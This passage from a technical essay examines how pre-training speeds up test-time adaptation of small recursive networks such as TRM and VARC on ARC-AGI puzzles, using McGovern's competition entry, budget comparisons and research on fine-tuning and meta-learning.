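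In the competition, the program loaded this network, created new embeddings for the hidden tasks and trained on their demonstration pairs for 12,500 steps. It used batches of 384 because the L4s had less memory. It updated only the embeddings for the first quarter of the steps, then the whole network. To save time, it then voted over 256 or 512 variants of each new input instead of 1,000. The entry scored 6.67% on the semi-private tasks.

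A network that starts from random parameters makes almost no progress in that many steps. McGovern's pre-training run started this way, and its score was still close to zero after 10,000 to 20,000 steps.

That comparison somewhat favours the pre-trained start, because the pre-training run spread its steps over 1,280 tasks, while a competition entry has to learn only the hidden ones. To account for this, McGovern estimates that training from scratch on 240 hidden tasks would cut the computation about fivefold, to some 150,000 steps. Each of those steps would use 768 examples, so the L4s, which use smaller batches, would need about 300,000 steps. The estimate assumes that each task needs as much training as before, and McGovern warns that a less varied training set might give worse results.

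McGovern reports no run from scratch on the hidden tasks, so the size of the advantage there is an extrapolation. After 15,000 steps of pre-training, each task had been presented 15,000 × 768 / 1,280 = 9,000 times on average, less than half as often as each hidden task was during adaptation. A random start can also work with enough training. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck reached 19.63% with TRM from scratch on the easier ARC-AGI-1, using about 16 times as many presentations per demonstration pair as McGovern's adaptation.

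### A simulation on public tasks

The competition was poorly suited to studying how adaptation proceeds, because McGovern could submit only once a day and received one score each time. To follow the score during training, McGovern needed public tasks that a pre-trained network had not seen. The ARC-AGI-2 network was unsuitable because it had already trained on the demonstration pairs of all the public evaluation tasks.

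McGovern instead took a TRM that Xin Gao had trained on ARC-AGI-1 and adapted it to the 120 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2, training only on the demonstration pairs. McGovern tracked pass@2 over the first 6,000 steps.

The score rose, and McGovern reports that a given improvement took orders of magnitude fewer steps than in the run from scratch. This result encouraged McGovern to enter the ARC-AGI-2 network in the competition. A failure would have been hard to interpret, because ARC-AGI-1 puzzles are much easier and might not have prepared the network for the harder set.

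Six of the 120 evaluation tasks also appear in ARC-AGI-1, so the old and new tasks were not fully separate. If earlier training enabled the network to solve all six, they would add 5 percentage points to its score, which is a lot for a network that usually scores below 10% on this set. McGovern prepared a version of the set without the six tasks, but the published curves use all 120, so McGovern considers the trends more informative than the exact scores. The competition score does not have this problem because it comes from hidden tasks.

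### What "far fewer steps" means

Pre-training and adaptation used different batch sizes and different numbers of tasks, so the saving depends on the unit used to compare them.

| | Pre-training | Adaptation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser steps | 750,000 | 12,500 | 60 |
| Sample presentations | 750,000 × 768 = 576 million | 12,500 × 384 = 4.8 million | 120 |
| Presentations per task | 576 million / 1,280 = 450,000 | 4.8 million / 240 = 20,000 | 22.5 |
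| Presentations per pair | 450,000 / 4.36 ≈ 103,000 | 20,000 / 3.2 = 6,250 | 16.5 |

McGovern's figure of 750,000 steps is approximate, but the data support it. The 1,280 tasks supplied about 5,575 training pairs, and training ran for 100,000 epochs, each using one variant of every pair. That makes 557.5 million presentations, or about 726,000 steps. Using 726,000 instead of 750,000 would lower every ratio by only 3%.

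The number of tasks in the adaptation phase matters more. The table assumes 240 tasks, the semi-private and fully private sets together. Lemes de Oliveira, Bobokhonov and colleagues (2026), in *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report*, describe the same workload for their own entry, with 240 tasks run in twelve hours on four L4 GPUs. They first ran their system on only half of the hidden tasks by mistake, and their score rose from 7.08% to 12.08% when they ran it on all of them. If McGovern's program had trained on only 120 tasks, each would have received 40,000 presentations and the saving per task would be about 11-fold.

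The last row differs from the one above it because the pre-training tasks had more pairs. McGovern also trained on the test pairs for most of these tasks, which gives an average of 4.36 pairs per task. The hidden tasks supply only demonstration pairs. The figure of 3.2 per task comes from the stand-in file that entrants used for development.

The number of steps is the least informative of these measures because it depends on an arbitrary choice of batch size. McGovern also tried adaptation with batches of 96, which did not improve the results. At that size, 4.8 million presentations would take 50,000 steps, and the saving in steps would be 15-fold instead of 60-fold, although the network would have processed the same number of examples.

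The adaptation steps were also larger. McGovern doubled the learning rates for adaptation, although the usual practice is to lower them when batches get smaller. TRM's optimiser is a version of Adam, which rescales the gradient so that the learning rate largely determines how far each step moves the parameters. Measured by step size, 12,500 adaptation steps are equivalent to about 25,000 pre-training steps, which reduces the saving from 60-fold to 30-fold.

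Total presentations are a better guide to the amount of computation, which the competition limited. Presentations per task are more relevant to how quickly the network learns a new puzzle, and they determine how much training the embeddings receive. Each of a task's 1,001 embeddings received about 450 presentations on average during pre-training but only about 20 during adaptation, whereas the trunk learned from all 4.8 million presentations.

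All these ratios somewhat overstate the saving, because the run from scratch ended at 10% and the pre-trained run at 6.67%. A stricter comparison would count the steps from scratch only until that run first reached 6.67%. If it did so halfway through, for example, every ratio in the table would halve.

The ratios also leave out pre-training itself, which took 576 million presentations. Suppose a new task needs 450,000 presentations from scratch but only 20,000 after pre-training. Pre-training then saves 430,000 presentations per new task, so it lowers the total only after 576 million / 430,000 ≈ 1,340 new tasks. The competition had only 240, so under this assumption McGovern's method used more computation in total than training from scratch would have, but almost all of it took place before the twelve hours began.

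### How reliable the scores are

Submissions of the same pre-trained network scored between 3.33% and 6.67% (four to eight of the 120 tasks), with minor changes to the procedure, such as how long the trunk stayed frozen. The headline score is the highest of these, so a new submission would probably score lower.

Chance alone could explain the whole range. Suppose the best submission solved the same four tasks as the worst, plus four more. If the two were equally good, the same submission would still be the only one to solve each of those four extra tasks one time in eight.

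The scores are stronger evidence that adaptation helped. If the adapted network could solve only 1% of such tasks, it would solve four or more out of 120 only about 3% of the time. According to ARC Prize, the winning team also used TRM-based components within the competition's limits. However, its score of about 24% came from combining them with a different test-time-trained model, so it is not a second measurement of TRM's adaptation.

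Before submitting, McGovern also tried to check the method by withholding ten of the public evaluation tasks from two further pre-training runs, then adapting the networks to them. Neither network solved any of the ten. This is very little evidence about the method, because a network that solves 6.67% of tasks has a 50% chance of failing all ten (0.9333¹⁰ ≈ 0.50). McGovern considered withholding 60 tasks instead, but the standard error at a score of 6.67% would still be 3.2 percentage points. Removing half of the most relevant tasks would also have changed the pre-training, since TRM's performance depends on how much data it has to fit.

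No adapted network matched the 10% that the pre-trained network had scored on the public tasks. That score came from transductive training on tasks of matched difficulty, so it shows roughly what TRM can do when new tasks get full training instead of a short adaptation.

Still, the gap of 3.3 points has a standard error of about 3.6, so it could easily be due to the choice of tasks. Scores also vary between training runs. The same basic recipe gave Jolicoeur-Martineau 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC Prize 6.2%, so McGovern's 10% may have been a lucky run. Short adaptation may score several points lower than full training or almost the same, and we can't tell which from these scores.

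### Continuing the pre-training

The pre-trained network's score was still rising when its training ended, so McGovern tried to improve the starting point by training it for another 72,000 steps, about 10% more. After adaptation in the competition, this version scored 3.33%, half the original's score.

McGovern had not saved the record of which embedding belonged to which task variant, so the extra training kept the pre-trained trunk but reinitialised all the embeddings, which then carried no information about their tasks. If the batch size was still 768, each new embedding received only about 43 presentations, a tenth as many as the old one had. McGovern suspects that the reinitialisation partly destroyed what the network had learned, or caused it to overfit, perhaps because the embeddings learned details of particular grids instead of general transformations.

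The drop may not be real, although that explanation for it is plausible. McGovern includes brief continued pre-training among the changes that produced the range of 3.33% to 6.67%, so this submission may be the one that scored 3.33%. A single low score is not enough to tell whether reinitialising the embeddings did any harm.

McGovern's company, Trelis, later continued a similar pre-training run with the embeddings intact. *Tiny Recursive Model Trained on Concept ARC ARC AGI II Training*, its documentation for the resulting network, reports about 15% on the public evaluation tasks after 200,000 epochs, with the score still rising. The training data also included pairs from RE-ARC, though it was unclear whether they helped. Longer pre-training can therefore improve TRM on tasks whose demonstration pairs it trained on, but this result does not show that the network adapts better to new tasks.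 Trelis could not test that because the competition no longer provided L4 GPUs. It guesses that the network might reach about 10% on the semi-private tasks, but calls this very speculative.

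## Why a pre-trained start is faster

McGovern concludes that pre-training can "pre-shape" a network so that it adapts faster to unseen tasks. This conclusion does not explain why the network adapts faster. Research on fine-tuning, most of it on photographs and text, offers four possible explanations.

| Explanation | What pre-training provides | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Reusable features | A trunk that already handles grids, colours, objects and copying | The saving shrinks when new tasks have little in common with old ones |
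| Better conditioning | Weights from which gradient descent moves quickly | Some saving remains even when the old features are useless |
| Few directions | A network that needs changes along only a few directions | Training a few hundred numbers works nearly as well as training all of them |
| A nearby start | Weights close to the solutions of many tasks | The adapted weights end up close to where they began |

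The explanations are compatible, and a network may benefit from all four.

### Distance and curvature in a two-parameter example

A toy problem with two parameters shows how the start affects the number of steps. Let e₁ and e₂ be the distances of the parameters from their best values, and let the loss be

L = ½(λ₁e₁² + λ₂e₂²)

The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ are curvatures, which determine how steeply the loss rises along each direction. The gradient along direction i is λᵢeᵢ, so one step of size η turns the error eᵢ into

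eᵢ − ηλᵢeᵢ = (1 − ηλᵢ)eᵢ

Every step therefore multiplies each error by a fixed factor. If ηλᵢ exceeds 2, the factor is below −1 and the error grows, so the direction with the largest curvature limits the step size for all directions. Progress is then slow along directions with much smaller curvature. A problem is badly conditioned if its largest curvature is many times its smallest.

The numbers below are invented. The step size is 0.05, and training stops when both errors are below 0.01.

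| Start | Errors e₁, e₂ | Curvatures λ₁, λ₂ | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1, 1 | 10, 0.1 | 919 |
| Ten times closer | 0.1, 0.1 | 10, 0.1 | 460 |
| Better conditioned | 1, 1 | 10, 2 | 44 |
| Closer and better conditioned | 0.1, 0.1 | 10, 2 | 22 |
| Only the steep direction wrong | 1, 0 | 10, 0.1 | 7 |
| Only the flat direction wrong | 0, 1 | 10, 0.1 | 919 |

Starting ten times closer only halves the number of steps, because the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. Raising the curvature in the flat direction 20-fold cuts the number about 21-fold. For distance alone to give a 60-fold saving in steps, like McGovern's, the error in the flat direction would have to start at about 0.0108, almost at the target. Raising the curvature in that direction a little over 50-fold would give the same saving from the original distance.

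In the last two rows, only one parameter has to change, yet one start needs 7 steps and the other 919. The few-directions explanation therefore needs a condition, since having few directions to change saves steps only if the loss is not flat along them.

The loss of a real network is not quadratic. Its curvature changes as the parameters move, and along some directions it curves downwards. TRM's optimiser also rescales the step for each parameter, which partly compensates for bad conditioning.

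More importantly, the toy problem has a single best point, which every start in the table approaches. Many parameter settings can fit three demonstration pairs, but some give the wrong answer for the new input, and the start can affect which setting training finds. When Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck trained TRM from scratch on each task with 51 variants, it scored 10.37% at their larger test-time budget. Pre-trained versions scored at least 28.00% with about a twentieth as many presentations. Longer training from scratch might narrow the gap, but the result suggests that pre-training does more than help training reach the same solution faster.

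### Features that carry over

To solve the gravity puzzle, a network has to tell coloured cells from background, find the bottom edge and copy a colour to another position. Many other ARC rules need the same operations. If the reusable-features explanation is right, a pre-trained trunk can already perform them and only has to learn from the demonstration pairs how to combine them.

Ingram and Merritt (2025) report a consistent result in *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning*. They trained a 1.7-million-parameter transformer on RE-ARC data and ran it on 120 ARC-AGI-2 tasks without fine-tuning. It predicted 89.37% of cells correctly but only 0.34% of whole grids.

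The cell score is weaker evidence than it looks, because a network can score highly by copying the input. In a 10-by-10 gravity puzzle with three coloured cells, copying gets at least 94 of the 100 cells right. A network with a high score may have learned a good deal about grids, or little more than that most cells stay the same.

Features from outside ARC can also be useful. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Intuition Vectors from Pretrained Representations Steer Diffusion-Based Reasoning*, converted grids into vectors with pre-trained image networks and used the difference between two grids' vectors to describe the transformation. Using these differences to identify which of 794 abstract reasoning tasks a pair belonged to gave up to 87.2% accuracy, compared with about 0.13% for random guessing. Recognising a known task is easier than carrying out a new rule, and typical colours or shapes may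 help. Still, the features contained a lot of information about the tasks, although nobody had trained them for that purpose.

*Natural Image Pretraining Improves Abstract Reasoning* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called Nat-ARC. According to Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, Nat-ARC starts from a vision model pre-trained without labels on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It then fine-tunes the model on each ARC task at test time, and it performs better than a VARC-like model.

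A network doesn't learn ARC's rules directly from pre-training on photographs, so whatever carries over must be more general. It could be features for edges, shapes and symmetry, or weights that are easier to train. A higher score after adaptation doesn't show that the network needed fewer steps.

### Faster learning on tasks the network partly handles

If features carry over, a network should learn a task faster when it can already do more of that task. Ingram and Merritt measured this most directly on ARC. They fine-tuned their pre-trained network on individual RE-ARC tasks, with 400 examples of each, and completed 302 of the 400 runs. They updated only low-rank adapters, with about 50,000 trainable parameters.

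They grouped the tasks by the share of cells that the network predicted correctly before fine-tuning:

| | Above 85% of cells | Below 70% of cells |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs to reach 90% of the group's own final score | 15 | 45 |
| Sample presentations | 6,000 | 18,000 |
| Final share of whole grids correct | 58.0% | 8.0% |

The threefold difference understates the contrast because each group is measured against its own final score. The first group gained roughly 52 points of grid accuracy in 15 epochs, while the second reached about 7% in 45.

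In the quadratic example, the time needed to remove 90% of an error depends on the curvature, not the starting distance. If the same held for networks, the slower group would be poorly conditioned, not just farther from the solution. But grid accuracy does not track loss closely, because a grid with one wrong cell counts as a failure. The loss can therefore fall for a long time before accuracy improves.

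Ingram and Merritt attribute the slow group to a poor match between the task and the transformer architecture. A simpler possible explanation is that easy tasks have a high initial cell accuracy and the network also learns them faster. Training the same network on the same tasks from random weights would help separate the effect of pre-training from that of task difficulty. If the network still learned the high-accuracy tasks three times faster, pre-training would not explain the difference.

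The tasks also came from the same pool of 400 that Ingram and Merritt used in pre-training, so only the examples were new to the network. The result therefore covers only readapting to a familiar rule, and the effect could be smaller for an unseen rule.

### Weights that are easier to train

An older experiment on photographs separated the benefit of reusable features from the other benefits of pre-trained weights. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What Is Being Transferred in Transfer Learning?*, took a network pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on other image collections. They cut the new images into square blocks, as small as a single pixel in some runs, and shuffled the blocks. Shuffling destroys the shapes that the network's features respond to but keeps the overall distribution of pixel values.

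The smaller the blocks, the less pre-training improved final accuracy on photographs and clip art, as the reusable-features explanation implies. The pre-trained network still learned faster than a randomly initialised one, even on images with almost no visual structure left. Neyshabur and colleagues attribute this advantage to low-level statistics learned in pre-training.

Transformers can get a similar benefit without pre-training. In *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers*, Trockman and Kolter (2023) found that in the attention layers of pre-trained vision transformers, the product of the query and key weight matrices was roughly the identity matrix, and the product of the value and projection matrices was roughly the negative identity matrix. They used a formula to generate new weights with this pattern. Networks that started from these weights trained faster than ordinary randomly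 initialised ones and reached higher accuracy, by more than four points on ImageNet.

The formula contains nothing learned from images, so reused features cannot explain the improvement. HRM, TRM and VARC are also transformers, and part of their advantage could have the same source. This seems likely for TRM because badly scaled weights could distort the signal again in every loop.

### Few directions to change

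A network with millions of parameters may need to change along only a few directions to learn a new task. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) measured this for language models in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They wrote the fine-tuned parameters as

θ = θ₀ + Pz

where θ₀ stands for the pre-trained parameters, z is a short list of trainable numbers and P is a fixed random matrix that spreads those numbers over the whole network. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest length of z that achieves 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning.

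In "Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning", training about 200 numbers was enough for RoBERTa-Large, a language model with about 355 million parameters, to reach 90% of the score of full fine-tuning on judging whether two sentences have the same meaning. That threshold is lower than it sounds, because about two thirds of the sentence pairs in the test do match, so always answering "yes" already gives roughly three quarters of the full fine-tuning score. The paper's more telling result is that the intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of trained values that reaches the threshold, fell as pre-training went on. This suggests that pre-training itself makes later tasks simpler to learn.

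*Specialization after Generalization* (Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why a small change can be enough. The theory assumes that data involve far more concepts than a network has dimensions, so the network must represent many concepts with overlapping vectors. It also assumes that each input involves only a few concepts and that the correct output is a weighted sum of them. A single output layer cannot assign the right weight to every overlapping concept at once. Test-time training can set the right weights for the few concepts that matter near one test example by letting the weights for other concepts become less accurate.

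They derive how much this can help. Let d₁ be the number of concepts, d₂ the number of dimensions and s the number of concepts active in one input. In a simple constructed case, a single output layer trained on everything has an average squared error of

1 − d₂/d₁

where always predicting zero has an error of 1. After test-time training on k similar examples, the squared error is at most of order

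σ² s log(d₁/s) / k

where σ² measures the noise in the labels. The total number of concepts enters this bound only through a logarithm. With 4,096 concepts, of which 16 are active, s log(d₁/s) is about 89, so the number of examples needed grows with 89 rather than 4,096.

To test the assumptions, Hübotter and colleagues used an auxiliary network to represent each image's 512-number vector with 4,096 concepts, only 16 of them active per image. For each test image, they trained a separate output layer on the 50 most similar training images. This raised ImageNet accuracy from 71.26% to 72.56%. About 180 concepts were active across a typical group of 50, but an output layer restricted to about 40 of them did just as well, at 72.64%.

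The specialised layers did worse on other inputs. In a related experiment on handwritten digits, test-time training raised accuracy from 98.57% to 99.01%, but when Hübotter and colleagues applied ten of the adapted layers to the whole test set, the layers' accuracy averaged 36.38%. Across images and text, the benefit of test-time training shrank as models grew, which fits the idea that adaptation makes up for limited capacity.

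By that reasoning, networks of 7 or 18 million parameters should have much to gain, provided that pre-training has already supplied the relevant concepts. The theory also takes the neighbours from the training data, whereas an unseen ARC rule may require an operation that the trunk cannot yet perform. The bound describes the error after the output layer has fitted its examples, so it does not predict how many steps the fitting takes.

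Results on ARC are mixed when updates are restricted to a small set of parameters. Ingram and Merritt's adapters, about 3% of the network's size, were enough for many familiar tasks, while McGovern got low scores with low-rank adapters on unseen tasks. The two networks and their training differ too much to attribute the contrast to familiarity alone.

### A start close to many solutions

Meta-learning looks deliberately for a start from which new tasks are quick to learn. The best-known method is MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017). Ordinary pre-training minimises the total loss over the training tasks at the current parameters, Σᵢ Lᵢ(θ). MAML minimises the loss after each task has had a step of its own:

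Σᵢ Lᵢ(θ − η∇Lᵢ(θ))

These two objectives can produce very different starts. Consider two invented tasks with one shared parameter θ. Task A has its solution at θ = 0 and a curvature of 1, while task B has its solution at θ = 10 and a curvature of 9. Ordinary pre-training gives θ = 9, close to the solution of the steeper task. With a step size of 0.1, one step covers 90% of the distance to task B's solution but only 10% of the distance to task A's. MAML therefore gives θ = 1, close to task A's solution, which is slower to reach. After one step on each task, the total loss is 4.05 from the MAML start and 32.85 from the ordinary one.

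This suggests that MAML finds weights that change rapidly and usefully for each task. Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* by freezing every layer except the last in MAML-trained image networks while the networks learned new classes from one or five examples of each. Accuracy fell by at most about two points. When all layers were free to adapt, those below the last barely changed, so in this setting most of MAML's benefit came from reusable features.

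HRM, TRM and VARC use ordinary pre-training, which could plausibly bring their weights close to the solutions of new tasks as a by-product. Neyshabur and colleagues found that two copies of a pre-trained network ended up close together after separate fine-tuning, and that the loss stayed low along the straight line between them. The loss rose along the line between two networks trained from random weights. Pre-training had apparently placed the network in a region of good solutions, and it stayed there during fine-tuning.

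### The advantage after one gradient step

In a simple enough model, the benefit of a pre-trained start can be calculated exactly. Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-context Learners*, did this for a transformer with a single, linear attention layer. The input x is a list of d random numbers, and each task has its own hidden weights β, which give the correct output βᵀx without noise. The network receives n worked examples in its prompt and predicts

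xᵀWXᵀy

where X and y are the inputs and outputs of those examples and W is the matrix to be trained. If the pre-training tasks vary equally in all directions, the best pre-trained W is the identity matrix divided by n + d + 1. Test-time training takes one gradient step on k further examples, with the best possible step size.

For large n and d, the remaining loss, as a fraction of the loss from always predicting zero, is approximately

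```
pre-trained start:   d/(n+d) − [k/(k+d)] × [d/(n+d)]³
zero start:          d/(k+d)
```

With n = 200 and d = 400, these formulas give:

| Test-time examples k | Pre-trained start | Zero start |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 360 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 800 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

The pre-trained start is better only while k is below about (n + d)²/(n + 2d), which is 360 here. The pre-trained matrix is a compromise between all possible tasks, and one gradient step can add only a rank-one correction, which cannot remove the parts that the new task does not need. A zero start has no such parts, so a rank-one correction can bring the loss close to zero if there are enough examples.

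The threshold also depends on how closely the new task matches the pre-training tasks. If the new task depends only on directions that were irrelevant to pre-training, the zero start does better than the pre-trained start for any number of examples. If the match is as close as possible, the threshold grows without limit as the problem gets larger.

Gozeten and colleagues found a similar crossover in a multilayer network with the GPT-2 architecture. They pre-trained it on one distribution of linear tasks, adapted it to another and varied the number of examples, k, from 64 to 512. The pre-trained network did better than a randomly initialised one when k was small, but worse when k was large.

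An ARC task has about three demonstration pairs, which seems to put it well within the range where pre-training helps. However, the calculation cannot give a threshold for ARC, because a thousand variants of three pairs are not a thousand independent examples. It also takes exactly one step from each start, so it compares how much they learn from the same data, not how many steps each needs to reach a given score.

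### What the ARC experiments can separate

ARC results rule out the simplest nearby-start explanation, that the pre-trained network already solves the new task. TRM treats all new tasks alike before adaptation, so even if its weights are close to many solutions, something has to change before it can apply a particular rule.

These results are also evidence against a strict form of feature reuse, in which the trunk already has every operation it needs and adaptation only has to select which ones to use. McGovern found that training only the embeddings left TRM's score near zero on unseen tasks. In contrast, the image networks of Raghu and colleagues lost little performance when only their last layer could change. TRM's trunk may lack some of the operations, or changing the embedding may not be enough to select the ones it has.

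Reusable features and better conditioning are much harder to tell apart. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck found that, at the smaller test-time budget with 51 variants, their lightest pre-training raised TRM's score from 2.38% to 28.00% but VARC's only from 26.12% to 34.88%. VARC may have fewer basic features to learn, because Hu and colleagues designed its canvas to build in assumptions that suit images. TRM's many loops may also make it much harder to train from random weights. Both explanations fit these results, and VARC's larger size may contribute too.

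Any features that carry over may be basic. McGovern suspects that much of what ARC tasks share concerns grid sizes and colours, not the transformations. A network that starts from random weights has to learn for every new puzzle that cells take one of ten colours and that grids have edges. Skipping this could save a pre-trained network many steps, even if no rule carried over.

Two controls would help explain the speed-up and take fairly little compute. The first is to shuffle the numbers within each of TRM's pre-trained weight matrices before adaptation, which destroys the features but keeps the size and spread of the weights. If the shuffled network still learned much faster than one with ordinary random weights, the scale of the weights would explain part of the speed-up. The second is to repeat the experiment of Neyshabur and colleagues on ARC by applying one fixed scrambling of the cells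 to every grid of a new task. This would keep the colours and the amount of background but separate neighbouring cells, so features for objects and shapes would be of little use. Neither McGovern nor Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck ran these controls.

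## Where the advantage of pre-training shrinks

McGovern's competition entry adapted for less than twelve hours, which is too short for a network with random weights to learn much. With more time, such a network might catch up with a pre-trained one, and pre-training would then save time without improving the final score. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck studied this on the 400 evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 by varying how much training TRM and VARC received before and during the test.

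### Forty combinations of budgets

They measure a training budget by its total number of sample presentations:

B = D × V × P

Here D is the number of demonstration pairs, V is the number of task variants including the original, and P is the number of times the network trains on each pair in each variant. A typical test task has D = 3. For a fixed B, more variants leave fewer presentations for each one:

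| Variants V | B = 15,300 | B = 300,300 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | P = 100 | P ≈ 1,963 |
| 1,001 | P ≈ 5 | P = 100 |

VARC normally uses P = 100 with the smaller budget, and TRM normally uses P = 100 with the larger one. The study ran both networks at all four combinations of P and budget.

For pre-training it used only the demonstration pairs of the ARC training tasks, without RE-ARC. The budget was 40 or 130 million presentations, spread over 51 or 1,001 variants of each task. A fifth condition skipped pre-training altogether. That makes 20 combinations per network, with these pass@2 scores in per cent:

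| Network | Pre-training (variants, presentations) | Test: 51 variants, 15,300 | Test: 51 variants, 300,300 | Test: 1,001 variants, 15,300 | Test: 1,001 variants, 300,300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | none | 2.38 | 10.37 | 1.87 | 19.63 |
| TRM | 51, 40M | 28.00 | 33.00 | 29.63 | 33.37 |
| TRM | 51, 130M | 29.00 | 33.37 | 31.37 | 37.50 |
| TRM | 1,001, 40M | 28.00 | 33.75 | 28.75 | 34.63 |
| TRM | 1,001, 130M | 31.87 | 35.13 | 32.25 | 35.75 |
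| VARC | none | 26.12 | 34.38 | 16.13 | 35.50 |
| VARC | 51, 40M | 34.88 | 39.37 | 32.37 | 39.25 |
| VARC | 51, 130M | 34.25 | 40.00 | 33.12 | 36.75 |
| VARC | 1,001, 40M | 28.75 | 35.75 | 28.63 | 35.13 |
| VARC | 1,001, 130M | 29.75 | 32.37 | 30.13 | 33.75 |

### How the head start changes

With 51 variants and 15,300 presentations, pre-training raised TRM's score by 26 to 29 points. With 1,001 variants and 300,300 presentations, it added 14 to 18. VARC's advantage started smaller, at 3 to 9 points, and almost disappeared, ending between −2 and +4.

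The gap narrows because networks without pre-training gain more from longer adaptation. Increasing the number of presentations twentyfold raised their scores by 8 to 19 points, compared with 3 to 7 points for the pre-trained networks. Longer adaptation helped in all 20 comparisons, and no other change in the study helped as consistently.

The advantage of pre-training depends on how many variants the presentations cover, as well as on their total number. VARC's head start was largest, at 12.5 to 17 points, when 15,300 presentations were spread over 1,001 variants. Spreading them so thinly lowered the score of the network trained from scratch from 26.12% to 16.13%, but changed the pre-trained scores by only −2.5 to +0.4 points. A network that starts from random weights apparently needs more than about five presentations of each variant per pair, whereas five or so are enough for a pre-trained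 one.

In 2025, ARC Prize guessed that HRM would score about 21% if it trained on each evaluation task alone, because a method by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu that works this way had scored 21%. TRM's 19.63% from scratch is close to that guess.

Each score in the table comes from a single run. Hu and colleagues ran their own version of VARC four times, and its scores had a standard deviation of 0.7 points. If that also holds here, random variation gives the difference between two single runs a standard deviation of about 1 point, and the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty. Pre-trained VARC did worse than VARC from scratch in three of 16 comparisons, by 0.37, 1.75 and 2.01 points, which is too little to show that pre-training did harm. TRM's advantage, however, is far too large to be random variation.

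### The saving in computing time

Pre-training can still save a lot of computing time where it no longer raises the score much. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck recorded how long all 400 tasks took on A100 GPUs:

| Network | 15,300 presentations per task | 300,300 presentations per task |
|---|---|---|
| TRM | 10–14 GPU-hours | 149–153 GPU-hours |
| VARC | 12–18 GPU-hours | 191–198 GPU-hours |

VARC scored 35.50% without pre-training, using 198 GPU-hours. With the lightest pre-training, it scored 34.88% and adaptation took 12.5 GPU-hours, or about 112 seconds per task instead of 1,785. Pre-training took another 86.5 GPU-hours, so the total was half that of training from scratch. At these rates, pre-training saves more compute than it uses after about 190 tasks.

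That figure is approximate because the study tested no budget between 15,300 and 300,300 presentations. VARC from scratch might have reached about 35% somewhat earlier.

For TRM, starting from a pre-trained model used less compute and gave better results than training from scratch. The lightest pre-training and the shortest adaptation together took 52 GPU-hours and reached 28.00%, while the best run from scratch took 153 GPU-hours and reached 19.63%.

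Earlier research on photographs also found that pre-training saved a lot of training time but improved accuracy only slightly. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) compared fine-tuning an ImageNet network with training the same network from random weights on a range of smaller image collections. Fine-tuning reached 93.3% accuracy on images of car models, compared with 92.7% from scratch, and 89.0% on images of aircraft, compared with 88.8%. To get close to its best accuracy, the network needed an average of 1,151 steps with fine-tuning and 19,531 from scratch, about 17 times as many.

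### Training from scratch can catch up

He, Girshick and Dollár (2018), in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, showed how such a gap closes over time. They trained networks to find and outline objects in COCO, a collection of about 118,000 labelled photographs. Some networks started from ImageNet weights and others from random ones. For one of the two network sizes they tested, the average precision, a score for how well the predicted boxes match the real objects, was:

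| Training steps | Random start | Pre-trained start |
|---|---|---|
| 180,000 | 36.8 | 40.3 |
| 270,000 | 39.5 | 40.8 |
| 360,000 | 40.6 | 40.9 |
| 450,000 | 40.7 | 40.9 |
| 540,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |

Pre-training added 3.5 points after 180,000 steps, which was then a typical length for fine-tuning, but nothing after 540,000. He and colleagues point out that the randomly initialized network needs this extra time because it has to learn edges and textures that the pre-trained network has already learned. The randomly initialized network caught up after roughly as much computation as pre-training and fine-tuning had taken together.

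The same result held with a tenth of the photographs, but that is still nearly 12,000 labelled images, while an ARC task has about three pairs. Creating variants of those pairs adds training examples but cannot settle every ambiguity in the rule. In the gravity puzzle, no rotation or recolouring of the first two pairs would rule out "move every coloured cell to the bottom row". A network with random weights might therefore fit all the variants perfectly and still give the wrong answer, however long it trains.

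Without pre-training, VARC still came close to its pre-trained score. One likely reason is that pre-training in this study used only 1,302 pairs from 400 tasks. Hu and colleagues, who added RE-ARC, found a much larger advantage. At VARC's usual test-time budget, their network scored 54.5% with pre-training and 26.4% without it. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck's network scored 26.12% from scratch at the same budget, so the test-time procedures seem closely comparable. Most of the difference between a 28-point advantage and one of 3 to 9 points must therefore come from pre-training.

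The larger advantage would also be much harder to erase by adapting for longer. Even with 20 times as many presentations, VARC from scratch reached only 35.50%, 19 points below the network pre-trained with RE-ARC. Whether a randomly initialized network can catch up therefore depends on how much useful practice the pre-training data provide and how long the network can adapt at test time.

*How to Train Your HRM*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, reports that pre-training HRM "can offer early gains, which may not persist". It studied how best to divide limited test-time compute, so its result concerns the same trade-off as the VARC and TRM study. McGovern's adaptation of TRM never matched the 10% that full training reached on the public tasks, and it was probably too short to show whether the gains from pre-training would persist.

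### When more pre-training does not help

Raising the pre-training budget from 40 to 130 million presentations improved TRM in all eight comparisons, by 0.4 to 4.1 points. It improved VARC in only four of eight, by at most 1.5 points, and the largest drop was 3.4 points.

The effect of longer pre-training on VARC also varied with the test-time budget. With short adaptation, the longer pre-training helped in three of four comparisons, and the average change over all four was +0.7 points. With long adaptation, it hurt in three of four, and the average change was −1.7 points. Longer pre-training may have left VARC better prepared but less able to change. However, the eight comparisons use only four pre-trained networks, so one unlucky pre-training run could affect several of them.

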